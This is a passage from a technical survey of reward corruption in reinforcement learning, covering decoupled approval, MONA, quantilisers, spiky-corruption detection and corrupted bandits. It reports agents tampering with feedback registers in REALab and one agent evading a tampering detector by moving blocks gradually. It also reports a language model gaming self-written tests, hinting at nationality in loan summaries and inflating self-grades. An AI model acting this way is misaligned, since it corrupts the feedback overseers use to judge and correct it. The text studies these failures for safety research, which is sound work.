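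With an offset that doesn't depend on the query, the average update in state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on the action, and the agent drew the action and the query independently. Its second factor is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

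$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The average update is therefore the same as if the ratings were uncorrupted. The proof fails for an agent that asks about its own action, because its query then determines $s'$ and the offset is no longer independent of the score function.

In the robot's case, let a single parameter $\theta$ control the probability of pressing, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score function is $1-p$ for pressing and $-p$ for washing. A robot that asks about its own action has an average update of

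$$p\cdot 10\,(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot 1\cdot p = 9p(1-p),$$

which always makes pressing more likely. With an independent query, the average update is

$$p\cdot 10p\,(1-p) - (1-p)(1+10p)\,p = -p(1-p),$$

which always makes pressing less likely, and is the same as with no button at all.

The offset still adds noise. At $p=\tfrac12$ the average update is $-0.25$, but individual updates range from $-5.5$ to $5$, so the direction takes several hundred steps to become clear. Larger offsets require more steps.

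### Differences are enough to choose

The agent can't recover the approval values themselves. Approvals of 1 and 0 with an average offset of 10 produce the same average ratings as approvals of 11 and 10 with no offset. It learns only how much better one action is than another in the same state. (Comparisons between a person's options leave a similar constant unknown.)

That is enough because approval already includes the value of wherever the action leads. It wouldn't be enough if the supervisor reported immediate rewards and each room's rewards had their own unknown offset. The robot could learn which action earns the most in the kitchen and which in the hall, but not which room to spend its time in. Decoupled approval works without knowledge of the offsets only because the supervisor has already compared the rooms.

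The cancellation also extends to some corruption that isn't a plain offset. If the rating is $\alpha_{s'}\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$, with a scale $\alpha_{s'}$ that doesn't depend on the query, then by the same algebra the average update is the uncorrupted one multiplied by the average of $\alpha_{s'}$. Suppose pressing the button replaces every rating with 10. The scale is then 0 after pressing and 1 after washing, so the average update is multiplied by $1-p$ but keeps its direction. Uesato and colleagues mention a channel that always returns a constant as a case where learning is impossible, and there $\alpha_{s'}$ is zero after every action. The No Free Lunch theorem pairs an environment that has accurate readings with a twin in which every reading is reversed. The scale in the twin is $-1$, so the agent would learn to prefer the worst action.

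### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning can fail here even when the action and the query are independent at every step, because its running estimates mix ratings from periods in which the agent behaved differently. Suppose that, for both actions and queries, the robot picks its current favourite 95 percent of the time and the other action 5 percent of the time, and that pressing is the favourite for half the run and washing for the other half.

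| Period | Average rating for washing | Average rating for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing is the favourite | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Washing is the favourite | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole run, all ratings pooled | 1.95 | 9.05 |

Washing is ahead by 1 in each period, but pressing is far ahead overall because the robot asks about pressing mostly while it is pressing, so most of the ratings for pressing include the extra 10. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding, because the changing policy influences both the query and the action.

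Their remedy is *importance sampling*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query that led to it. Rare queries then count for more, and in the example the averages become 6 for washing and 5 for pressing. The agent must also keep asking about every action with some minimum probability, including actions it has almost stopped taking, or the correction could become arbitrarily large. With these changes, they prove that in every state the agent keeps revisiting, the learned values $Q_t$ satisfy

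$$\big(Q_t(s,k)-Q_t(s,k')\big) - \big(\delta(s,k)-\delta(s,k')\big) \to 0$$

with probability one. The learned ranking of actions therefore converges to the supervisor's ranking. Policy gradients need no separate correction, because $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$ already divides by the probability of the query.

Uesato and colleagues ran each version of Q-learning 100 times on the two-action example, with random starting values. The corrected version favoured the right action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none without an independent query. Decoupled policy gradients reached the same threshold in 95 runs, and failed only when the starting policy favoured one action so strongly that the agent explored too little.

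### An action that recommends itself

The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the ratings only of queries about themselves. Suppose the robot can show its supervisor an advertisement for robot advertisements. This adds 10 to the rating for showing the advertisement and leaves the rating for washing at 1. If the robot shows it with probability $p$, the average rating for showing it is $10p$, and the average update is

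$$p(1-p)(10p-1).$$

The update makes the advertisement less likely when $p$ is below 0.1 and more likely when it is above 0.1. A robot that starts at $p = 0.05$ will tend to give up advertising, whereas one that starts at $p = 0.2$ will tend to advertise almost all the time. An agent that asks about its own action has no such threshold and always becomes more likely to advertise. Decoupling therefore still helps, but only if the action starts out rare enough. If the advertisement added 1,000 points, the threshold would be 0.001.

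Uesato and colleagues suggest that guarantees may still hold in cases like this if self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough, but they leave the proof to future work. A lasting effect would make such a proof harder. While the supervisor remains convinced, the supervisor rates advertising 10 and washing 1, whatever the robot does, so the average update on those steps favours advertising even if the robot rarely advertises. A lasting offset still cancels if it applies equally to every query.

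The assumption that corruption affects every query equally is too strong for many real settings. It is plausible for a mechanical fault that shifts a scale, or for a supervisor whose good mood raises all ratings equally. It is much less plausible for persuasion, which usually favours something in particular.

### What the supervisor has to know

Decoupling removes only the effect of an action on its own rating. If the supervisor wrongly approves of an action, the error is in $\delta$ rather than $c$, and the agent will learn to take that action. For example, if the supervisor judged the CoastRunners boat by its points, the agent would still learn to circle the lagoon.

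The supervisor must therefore judge long-term consequences well, including those of actions the agent never takes. Uesato and colleagues note that judging untaken actions can be harder than rating what happened, because the supervisor has to imagine their results. As with a reward estimate, errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in the approval of each action can make the agent lose up to $2\varepsilon$ at every step.

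The guarantees also don't bound how quickly the agent learns. The policy-gradient result concerns the average update, and the Q-learning result concerns the limit for a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Neither gives a regret rate like the one for the two-phase agent. An agent may press the button many times before it learns not to, and its exploration can still lead it into a trap. There is no proof that the policy converges to the best one when the agent uses a neural network, which generalises across states.

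### The REALab experiment

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues built for simulated 3D worlds with no protected reward channel. All feedback passes through *registers*, physical objects in the world. A typical register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes a number. If the agent moves one block, it corrupts the next reading; moving the other corrupts all later readings.

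In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. A neural network trained on the true rewards simulated the human supervisor and was not designed to penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

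| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards, no registers in use | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a baseline for accidental contact, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Decoupled policy gradients matched that agent's tampering rate.

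Each figure is an average over only two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by about 20. The drop from 18 to 6 percent is therefore probably real. The difference between returns of 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to mean much, because returns varied by up to 1 between runs. The proofs don't explain these results, because Uesato and colleagues say that REALab violates the assumption of query-independent corruption.

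They also tried a more obvious defence, a neural network that detected tampering and ended the episode. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

In a separate test with 1,000 randomly generated environments of 10 states and 4 actions, decoupled policy gradients achieved at least 80 percent of the supervisor's own return in every environment. Without decoupling, the agent did so in 35 percent of them.

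### Decoupling and short horizons

Besides using an independent query, decoupled approval differs from standard reinforcement learning in that its agents learn from a better-informed signal and optimise each step separately. In the REALab task, these other changes account for most of the reduction in tampering, lowering it from 78 to 26 percent for Q-learning. Decoupling then lowers it to 12 percent, with the supervisor and the horizon unchanged.

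Kumar and colleagues report that the standard agent headed straight for the registers and ignored the apples. The approval agent collected apples until its route passed close to a register, then picked the register up. An agent that optimises one step at a time has no reason to walk towards a distant register unless the supervisor approves of the walk, but it will pick up one within reach unless the query is independent.

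When the route to the goal passes no opportunity to tamper, a short horizon may be enough to prevent tampering if the supervisor also penalises it. In a second REALab task, with a simulated supervisor that did so, standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68 percent of episodes and approval agents without decoupling in 1 percent. The approval agents tampered often when the supervisor didn't penalise tampering, so the short horizon alone can't explain their low rate.

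*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the horizon more cleanly. In MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the agent optimises only its next reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It receives ratings for the actions it actually takes. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to influence future states or rewards. The agent does have an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

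In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then a program that returned a constant. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests it hadn't seen. MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as code that looks up the expected answers to the tests.

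In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which MONA prevented. But the hints returned when each summary was approved according to how well a fixed copy of the model scored when it made the decision. Farquhar and colleagues describe this arrangement as conceptually related to decoupled approval, but it has no independent query, since the summary still affects its own score. The failure is therefore better evidence about the supervisor than about decoupled approval. Approval based on outcomes rewards whatever produces a good score, even with a short horizon.

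It is still unclear how well a learned supervisor would do. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) revisits MONA's third test, a grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited this in 91.5 percent of cases, and agents trained using MONA with exact approval never did. Heath replaced the exact approval with a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with exact approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have learned too little to cheat.

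*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* varies whether a model controls its own reward while keeping the horizon fixed. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered a question and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. On summarisation, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Control over the reward therefore explains part of the inflation, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. The paper calls the second condition decoupled, but that condition gives the model the true reward through a secure channel. Decoupled approval is meant for agents that have no such channel.

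## Limiting the damage without extra feedback

Decoupled approval needs a supervisor who can rate actions the robot didn't take. A robot in an ordinary CRMDP has only a sensor for the room it is in, so it can't check one reading of the shower against another. It can still limit its losses by pursuing high readings less single-mindedly. If it knows that the true reward changes gradually from room to room, it may also be able to detect false readings.

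### Choosing at random among high readings

The two Bayesian agents did badly in an easy environment because each settled in a single favourite state, which could be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues propose a *quantilising agent* instead. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor, whose paper on "quantilizers" MIRI announced in 2015. The agent walks at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from

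$$S^\delta = \{s : \hat{R}(s) \ge \delta\},$$

the states with readings of at least $\delta$, and goes there and stays.

Suppose that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that none is known to be safe, and that the environment is easy, so at least $m = (1-\delta)|S|$ states have a true reward of $\delta$ or more. Corruption can hide $k$ of these good states by pushing their readings below $\delta$. It can also promote $j$ poor states by raising their readings to $\delta$ or more. Since $k + j \le q$, the chance of picking a promoted state is at most

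$$\frac{j}{m-k+j} \le \frac{q-k}{m-k} \le \frac{q}{m},$$

provided that $q < m$. A promoted state may be worth nothing, but any other state in $S^\delta$ is worth at least $\delta$. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

This is largest at $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, where it equals $(1-\sqrt{q/|S|})^2$. No policy earns more than 1 per step, so the average regret per step tends to at most

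$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

The published proof applies the easy-environment condition to the readings, but the condition is about true rewards. Counting the hidden states separately, as above, closes that gap. If some states are safe, $|S|$ should count only the risky ones, because the condition doesn't cover the others.

In a house with 1,000 rooms, one of them corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968, and about 32 rooms are worth at least that much. The robot loses up to 0.032 per step by accepting a room that isn't the best, and up to another 0.031 because it has about a one in 32 chance of picking the corrupt room. The total loss is at most about 0.06 per step.

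| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Bound on loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

When corruption is rare, the bound is roughly twice the square root of the corrupt share, so the share must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound. The bound in the last row is uninformative, because an agent that ignores its readings and picks a room at random already loses less than 0.5 per step in an easy environment. The bound is below 0.5 only if fewer than about 8.6 percent of the states are corrupt. With 100 risky states and two corrupt ones, the quantilising agent loses at most 0.26 per step, while the Bayesian agents could lose 0.99.

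### A loss that never shrinks

This bound is constant per step, so the agent's total regret can grow linearly. At 0.06 per step, it may lose about 60,000 units of reward over a million steps. The agent never learns which readings are false, and $R$ remains unidentified.

The 0.06 figure is also an average over the agent's random choice. In the house with 1,000 rooms, the robot usually does very well, but about one time in 32 it settles in the corrupt room and may earn nothing for the rest of the run. If it occasionally drew a new room, its long-run average would be about the same but depend less on luck.

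No agent can guarantee sublinear regret under these assumptions. In the earlier example with four risky states, the only best state is $s_1$ in one possible environment and $s_4$ in another. Since the readings are the same in both, every agent keeps losing reward in at least one of them.

Randomisation helps because it breaks the link between what the agent prefers and where it ends up. Everitt and colleagues compare it to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few. They also suggest that a quantilising agent might do well at CoastRunners, where circling the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than a winning strategy. A threshold about 20 percent below the top score would therefore probably include many ways of winning the race.

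### Why random actions are not enough

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already act partly at random. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random. A *softmax* agent gives every action some chance of being chosen, and a higher chance to actions that look better. Neither agent has a guarantee like the quantilising agent's.

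The counterexample is the earlier environment with 100 actions, where an agent that picks actions at random spends only 1 percent of its time in $s_1$. Suppose $s_1$ has a true reward of 0.99, which the agent observes correctly, while $s_2$ has a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. The ε-greedy and softmax agents favour the actions that lead to $s_2$, so they spend even less time in $s_1$ and lose more than 0.98 per step, however their randomness is tuned. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 picks each state, rather than each action, with equal probability and loses 0.495 per step.

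### When the agent can't stay in one place

The simple quantilising agent must be able to stay in whichever state it chooses. In most environments it has to keep moving, so it must choose a policy instead of a state. Picking at random among high-scoring policies isn't safe, because thousands of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues therefore look at where each policy's reward comes from. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the long-run share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The state contributes $d_\pi(s)\hat{R}(s)$ to the policy's average observed reward. A set of states $S_i$ is *δ-value supporting* for policy $\pi_i$ if each state in it contributes at least $\delta/|S_i|$. The general agent chooses non-overlapping supporting sets that together contain as many states as possible. It then picks a state at random from all of these sets and follows the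 policy whose set contains that state. Policies with larger supporting sets are therefore more likely to be chosen, and a single corrupt state does them less harm.

If $S^\delta$ now stands for all the states in these sets, the average regret is at most

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{|S^\delta|}\right).$$

To see why, suppose that $q_i$ of the states in $S_i$ are corrupt. The uncorrupted states still contribute at least $\delta(1-q_i/|S_i|)$ of true reward per step. The agent picks $\pi_i$ with probability $|S_i|/|S^\delta|$, so its true reward per step, averaged over the policies, is at least $\delta(1-q/|S^\delta|)$.

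Suppose a robot can circle any of five loops, each with four rooms that read 0, 1, 0 and 1. Each room that reads 1 contributes 0.25 per step, so the two in each loop support the policy of circling it with $\delta = 0.5$. If at most one of the ten rooms that read 1 is corrupt, the robot earns at least 0.45 per step. The theorem's bound allows a loss of up to 0.55 because it compares the robot with a perfect score of 1. If no policy can earn more than 0.5, the real loss is at most 0.05.

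The theorem assumes that under every fixed policy, the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it starts. Strictly, this excludes a house where the robot can stay in any room, because a robot that always stays put spends all its time in the room where it started. But the proof requires this property only for the policies the agent might select, so it still covers the simple case.

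The general agent is only of theoretical use because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy. A grid with 25 tiles and five actions has about $3\times10^{17}$ deterministic policies alone. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes a more practical approach to a related problem, in which the reward function contains an unknown penalty. It shows that the agent can choose its action from the current state and time alone, and it gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

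### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues also ran softmax and quantilising agents in the grid where Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. One of the grid's 25 tiles was corrupt, up to four were goals worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. For this proportion of corrupt tiles, the theorem's recommended threshold is 0.8. The table shows average true reward after a million steps, with the standard deviation over 100 runs for the quantilising agents.

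| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Expected from the definition | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

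The standard deviation for Q-learning was at most 0.005 because it ended up on the corrupt tile every time. The quantilising agents' results varied widely because each run depended on which tile the agent picked.

With one goal, the recommended threshold did worst, at 0.049. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply here because high rewards are too rare. It requires that at most 20 tiles (80 percent) be worth less than 0.8, but this grid has 24. Even an ideal quantilising agent would end up on the corrupt tile half the time.

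That doesn't explain why the threshold of 0.2 did so much better. No tile has a reading between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same tiles, and all three agents should average a true reward of 0.45. Observed and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, by 1, so the gap between an agent's average observed and true rewards equals the share of time it spent there. With one goal, the shares were 46, 81 and 93 percent for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but the definition implies 50 percent for all three. The agents with a threshold of 0.2 also had an average observed reward of 0.838, lower than the reading of either tile they were supposed to choose from. The agents in the experiment must therefore have behaved differently from the definition, and the paper doesn't explain how. With two or four goals, the results are mostly close to what the definition implies.

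### Starting from human behaviour

A uniform choice among all states is a poor starting point when most options are senseless. Taylor's quantiliser can start from any distribution of actions, such as the distribution of human actions. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true value of an action as $U(a) + I(a)$, where $U$ is the reward the agent is given and $I$ is whatever that reward leaves out. The agent ranks human demonstrations by $U$ and imitates a random one from the top fraction $\alpha$. It therefore takes no action more than $1/\alpha$ times as often as the demonstrators did.

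Suppose that $I$ is never positive, so $U$ never understates an action's value, and that the demonstrators' average hidden cost is at most $k$. Then the agent's average hidden cost is at most $k/\alpha$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{\alpha}.$$

The simple quantilising agent's bound contains the same term. If corruption only inflates readings, then for an agent that picks a state at random, the observed reward exceeds the true reward by at most $q/|S|$ on average. If the agent picks only from a share $1-\delta$ of the states, this limit rises to $q/((1-\delta)|S|)$.

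The guarantee disappears if the given reward can understate the true reward as well as overstate it. If half of the demonstrations contain a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the hidden effects average to zero, but the agent may select only harmful demonstrations. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

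In experiments on three simulated control tasks and games, quantilisers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the given reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward but the given reward measures how far it leans. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilisers could only approximate the top share of demonstrations from a limited sample.

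### Conservative choices by language models

The same trade-off arises in *Best-of-N* sampling, which draws $N$ answers from a language model and returns the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, so Best-of-N returns any given answer at most $N$ times as often as the language model would by itself. It behaves like a quantiliser with $\alpha = 1/N$, and its limit on hidden costs loosens as $N$ grows.

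Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on every method that uses only such samples, their probabilities and their scores. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers. Let $C^*$ measure how rare the desired answers are, so that $C^*$ is 100 for an answer that the language model gives one time in 100. For any method and any attainable $C^*$ of at least 16, there is a case where the expected loss is at least

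$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a typical error of 0.01, this is 0.025 if $C^*$ is 100 and 0.25 if $C^*$ is 10,000. The loss recurs on every prompt of this kind until the reward model changes, so total regret is again linear in the worst case.

They also prove that Best-of-N eventually gets worse as $N$ increases, and propose a method that doesn't. It uses a measure called the $\chi^2$ divergence to penalise answers that depart too far from what the language model would normally say. They show that its regret is the best possible in their framework. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that this penalty makes an answer's probability rise only linearly with its score. The more common penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, makes it rise exponentially, so a single badly inflated score can dominate. In tests on school mathematics problems, Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then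 fell, while the new method's didn't fall.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains an agent for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the observed one. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the agent's improvement over a reference policy, and training raises that bound. An agent can satisfy such a guarantee and still fall far short of the best policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) achieves regret that grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, but it uses people's preferences as extra feedback.

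### Smooth rewards and spiky corruption

An agent can do better than a constant loss if it knows enough about the shape of the true reward. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent knows a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two states, and that the true reward never changes by more than this distance:

$$|R(x)-R(y)| \le d(x,y).$$

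Two states *conflict* if their readings differ by more than $d(x,y)$, which means at least one of them is corrupt. The corruption is *spiky* if every corrupt state has more conflicts with honest states than any honest state has in total. At least one state must be honest.

The detection algorithm ranks all states by their number of conflicts and works down the list. It marks a state as corrupt if it still conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state that doesn't.

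Suppose seven rooms stand along a corridor. Their true rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and the robot knows that the rewards of neighbouring rooms differ by at most 0.1. The third room's sensor reads 1 instead of 0.3.

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Conflicts | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third room comes first in the ranking, so the algorithm marks it. Every other conflict involves that room, so the algorithm finds no more and stops.

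This works in general because every corrupt state ranks ahead of every honest one in spikiness. Each corrupt state also conflicts with at least one honest state that is still unmarked, so the algorithm marks the corrupt state. Once it has marked all the corrupt states, only honest ones remain, and these never conflict with each other.

Honest states conflict only with corrupt ones, so an honest state has at most $q$ conflicts. Corruption is therefore spiky whenever each corrupt state conflicts with more than $q$ honest states. The other rooms' readings give indirect evidence about a room's reward, as they did when the robot knew that only one room had a charging dock. This evidence can still mislead when most readings are false. If five rooms are all worth 0 and three of them read 1, each honest room has three conflicts and each corrupt room has only two. The algorithm then marks the two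 honest rooms as corrupt and treats the other three as honest.

Besides counting conflicts, Mancuso and colleagues propose adding up their sizes, a measure they call the total Lipschitz violation. The printed formula adds up

$$\min\{0,\ |\hat{R}(x)-\hat{R}(y)|-d(x,y)\},$$

which is zero for every conflict and negative for many pairs that agree. The minimum should be a maximum. With that correction, the third room scores 2.3 in the corridor example and no other room scores more than 0.7.

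### When the agent loses nothing

Detecting a false reading doesn't reveal the true reward, but the honest states put limits on it. The true reward of a corrupt state $x$ must be at least

$$\mathrm{lb}(x) = \max_{y\ \text{honest}}\big(R(y)-d(x,y)\big),$$

and there is a matching upper limit, $\mathrm{ub}(x)$. In the corridor, both limits for the third room are 0.3, so the robot recovers its reward exactly. Usually there is a gap between them.

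After detection, the agent replaces each corrupt reading with $\mathrm{lb}(x)$ and finds the best policy for the resulting rewards. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this policy has zero regret if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. Let $\pi^*$ be that policy, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, and write $G$ and $G_{\mathrm{lb}}$ for total reward under $R$ and $\mathrm{lb}$. Then

$$G(\pi) \ge G_{\mathrm{lb}}(\pi) \ge G_{\mathrm{lb}}(\pi^*) = G(\pi^*).$$

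The first step holds because $\mathrm{lb}$ never exceeds $R$, the second because $\pi$ is optimal for $\mathrm{lb}$, and the last because $\pi^*$ visits only honest states. The final policy has zero regret, but an agent that starts without the readings still loses reward while it collects them.

If every optimal policy passes through a corrupt state, the agent may wrongly avoid that state. If it plans with the upper limits instead, its regret is at most the sum of the gaps $\mathrm{ub}(x)-\mathrm{lb}(x)$ along its path. An agent that can ask a supervisor a few questions could also use this bound to choose them, by asking about the state whose answer would reduce the bound most.

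The experiments used a version of the algorithm that checks each trajectory as the agent learns, which requires the corruption to be spiky within every trajectory. Both test environments are five-by-five grids, with a goal worth 10 in one corner and the agent starting in the opposite corner. The true reward falls by 1 with each step away from the goal, counting a diagonal step as one. In *Corners*, the other two corners show a reward of 11 but are worth only 6. Each of these two corners has eight conflicts, and no uncorrupted tile has more than two, so the corruption is spiky. *OnTheWay* adds two corrupt tiles that the best route can't avoid.

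| Grid | Agent | True reward per episode | Episodes to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Trusts its readings | 48 | 5,421 |
| Corners | Detects corruption | 64 | 57,000 |
| Corners | Sees the true reward | 64 | 31,410 |
| OnTheWay | Trusts its readings | 48 | 4,194 |
| OnTheWay | Detects corruption | 64 | 94,380 |
| OnTheWay | Sees the true reward | 64 | 45,310 |

The detecting agent learned the optimal policy in both grids, but needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that saw the true reward. The theorem does not guarantee the agent's success in OnTheWay. Each corrupt tile on the best route there is next to an uncorrupted tile worth 9, so the corrupt tile's lower limit is 8, the same as its true reward. (The paper's diagram gives the limit as 6, but its distance rule gives 8.) The agent therefore had no reason to avoid that route.

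Mancuso and colleagues introduce their method as an alternative to the quantilising agent, which they wrongly credit with sublinear regret. Their own agent can do better than a constant loss because it is given $d$, which a designer may find hard to supply. If $d$ is too large, false readings cause no conflicts, and if it is too small, uncorrupted states conflict with each other. In the grid that Everitt and colleagues used, a goal worth 0.9 sits among tiles worth 0.1, so the true reward itself jumps by 0.8 between neighbouring tiles. A designer who measured distance in steps would have to allow jumps of that size but forbid jumps of 0.9 to tell the goal from the corrupt tile.

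## Corruption with a limited total budget

A robot can also learn from a faulty channel if it knows that the faults add up to at most some total $C$ over the whole run. The average of $n$ readings of one reward is then off by at most $C/n$, apart from ordinary noise, so the robot can recover the true reward from enough readings. Averaging doesn't correct the shower sensor, because that sensor is wrong on every visit.

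### Bandits and two kinds of adversary

Most of this work concerns single-state bandits, whose $K$ actions are called *arms*. Arm $i$ gives a random reward between 0 and 1. Its *gap* $\Delta_i$ is the best arm's average reward minus its own, so the agent's regret in true reward is the sum of the gaps of the arms it pulls. An adversary may change the rewards the agent sees. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of click fraud. A website learns from clicks which advertisement to show, and a competitor's bots keep triggering one advertisement without ever clicking on it.

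If $r_t(a)$ is the true reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $\hat{r}_t(a)$ is the observed reward, the total corruption is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a|\hat{r}_t(a)-r_t(a)| \le C.$$

This sum includes corruption of arms that the agent doesn't pull. It suits a *weak* adversary, which must choose the corruption of every arm before the agent picks one, although it may know the agent's probability of picking each arm. A *strong* adversary sees the pick first and needs to corrupt only that arm, so the sum then usually includes only the corruption of the arm that the agent pulled.

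The timing matters because a strong adversary can hide a good arm by corrupting only the rounds in which the agent pulls it. Suppose one arm has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and the adversary reports 0 the first $C$ times the agent pulls the good arm. The agent sees only zeros until it has pulled that arm more than $C$ times. In the first $KC/2$ rounds, it can pull fewer than half of the arms that often. If the good arm is one of the remaining arms, the agent loses at least $KC/2 - C$, which is 2,450 for 100 arms and a budget of 50. Randomising its choices can at most halve this loss. A weak adversary would have to corrupt every round, whether or not the agent pulled the good arm, and would exhaust its budget after $C$ rounds.

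### Every agent can lose C/2

Even a weak adversary can always cause some loss. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1/2 and arm B gives a fixed reward of either 0 or 1. During the first $2C$ rounds, the adversary reports arm B's reward as 1/2. Each report is off by 1/2, so the total corruption is $C$.

The agent sees a reward of 1/2 whichever arm it pulls, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Let $n$ be the expected number of times it pulls arm B in those $2C$ rounds. If B's true reward is 0, the agent loses $n/2$. If B's true reward is 1, it loses $(2C-n)/2$. The two losses add up to $C$, so at least one of them is at least $C/2$. Similarly, the regrets of twin environments add up to a constant in the No Free Lunch theorem.

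Knowing $C$ doesn't help, because the agent still has to choose during those rounds. But the loss stops there, since an uncorrupted reading of B after round $2C$ resolves the ambiguity. Worst-case regret can therefore be sublinear only if $C$ grows more slowly than $T$.

### A race between fast and slow learners

*Active arm elimination* is a standard algorithm for bandits without corruption. It pulls the arms in turn and drops an arm once its average is clearly below another's. After $n$ pulls, an average is usually within about $\sqrt{\log T/n}$ of the true mean. The algorithm therefore drops an arm with gap $\Delta$ after about $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls, which add about $\log T/\Delta$ to the regret.

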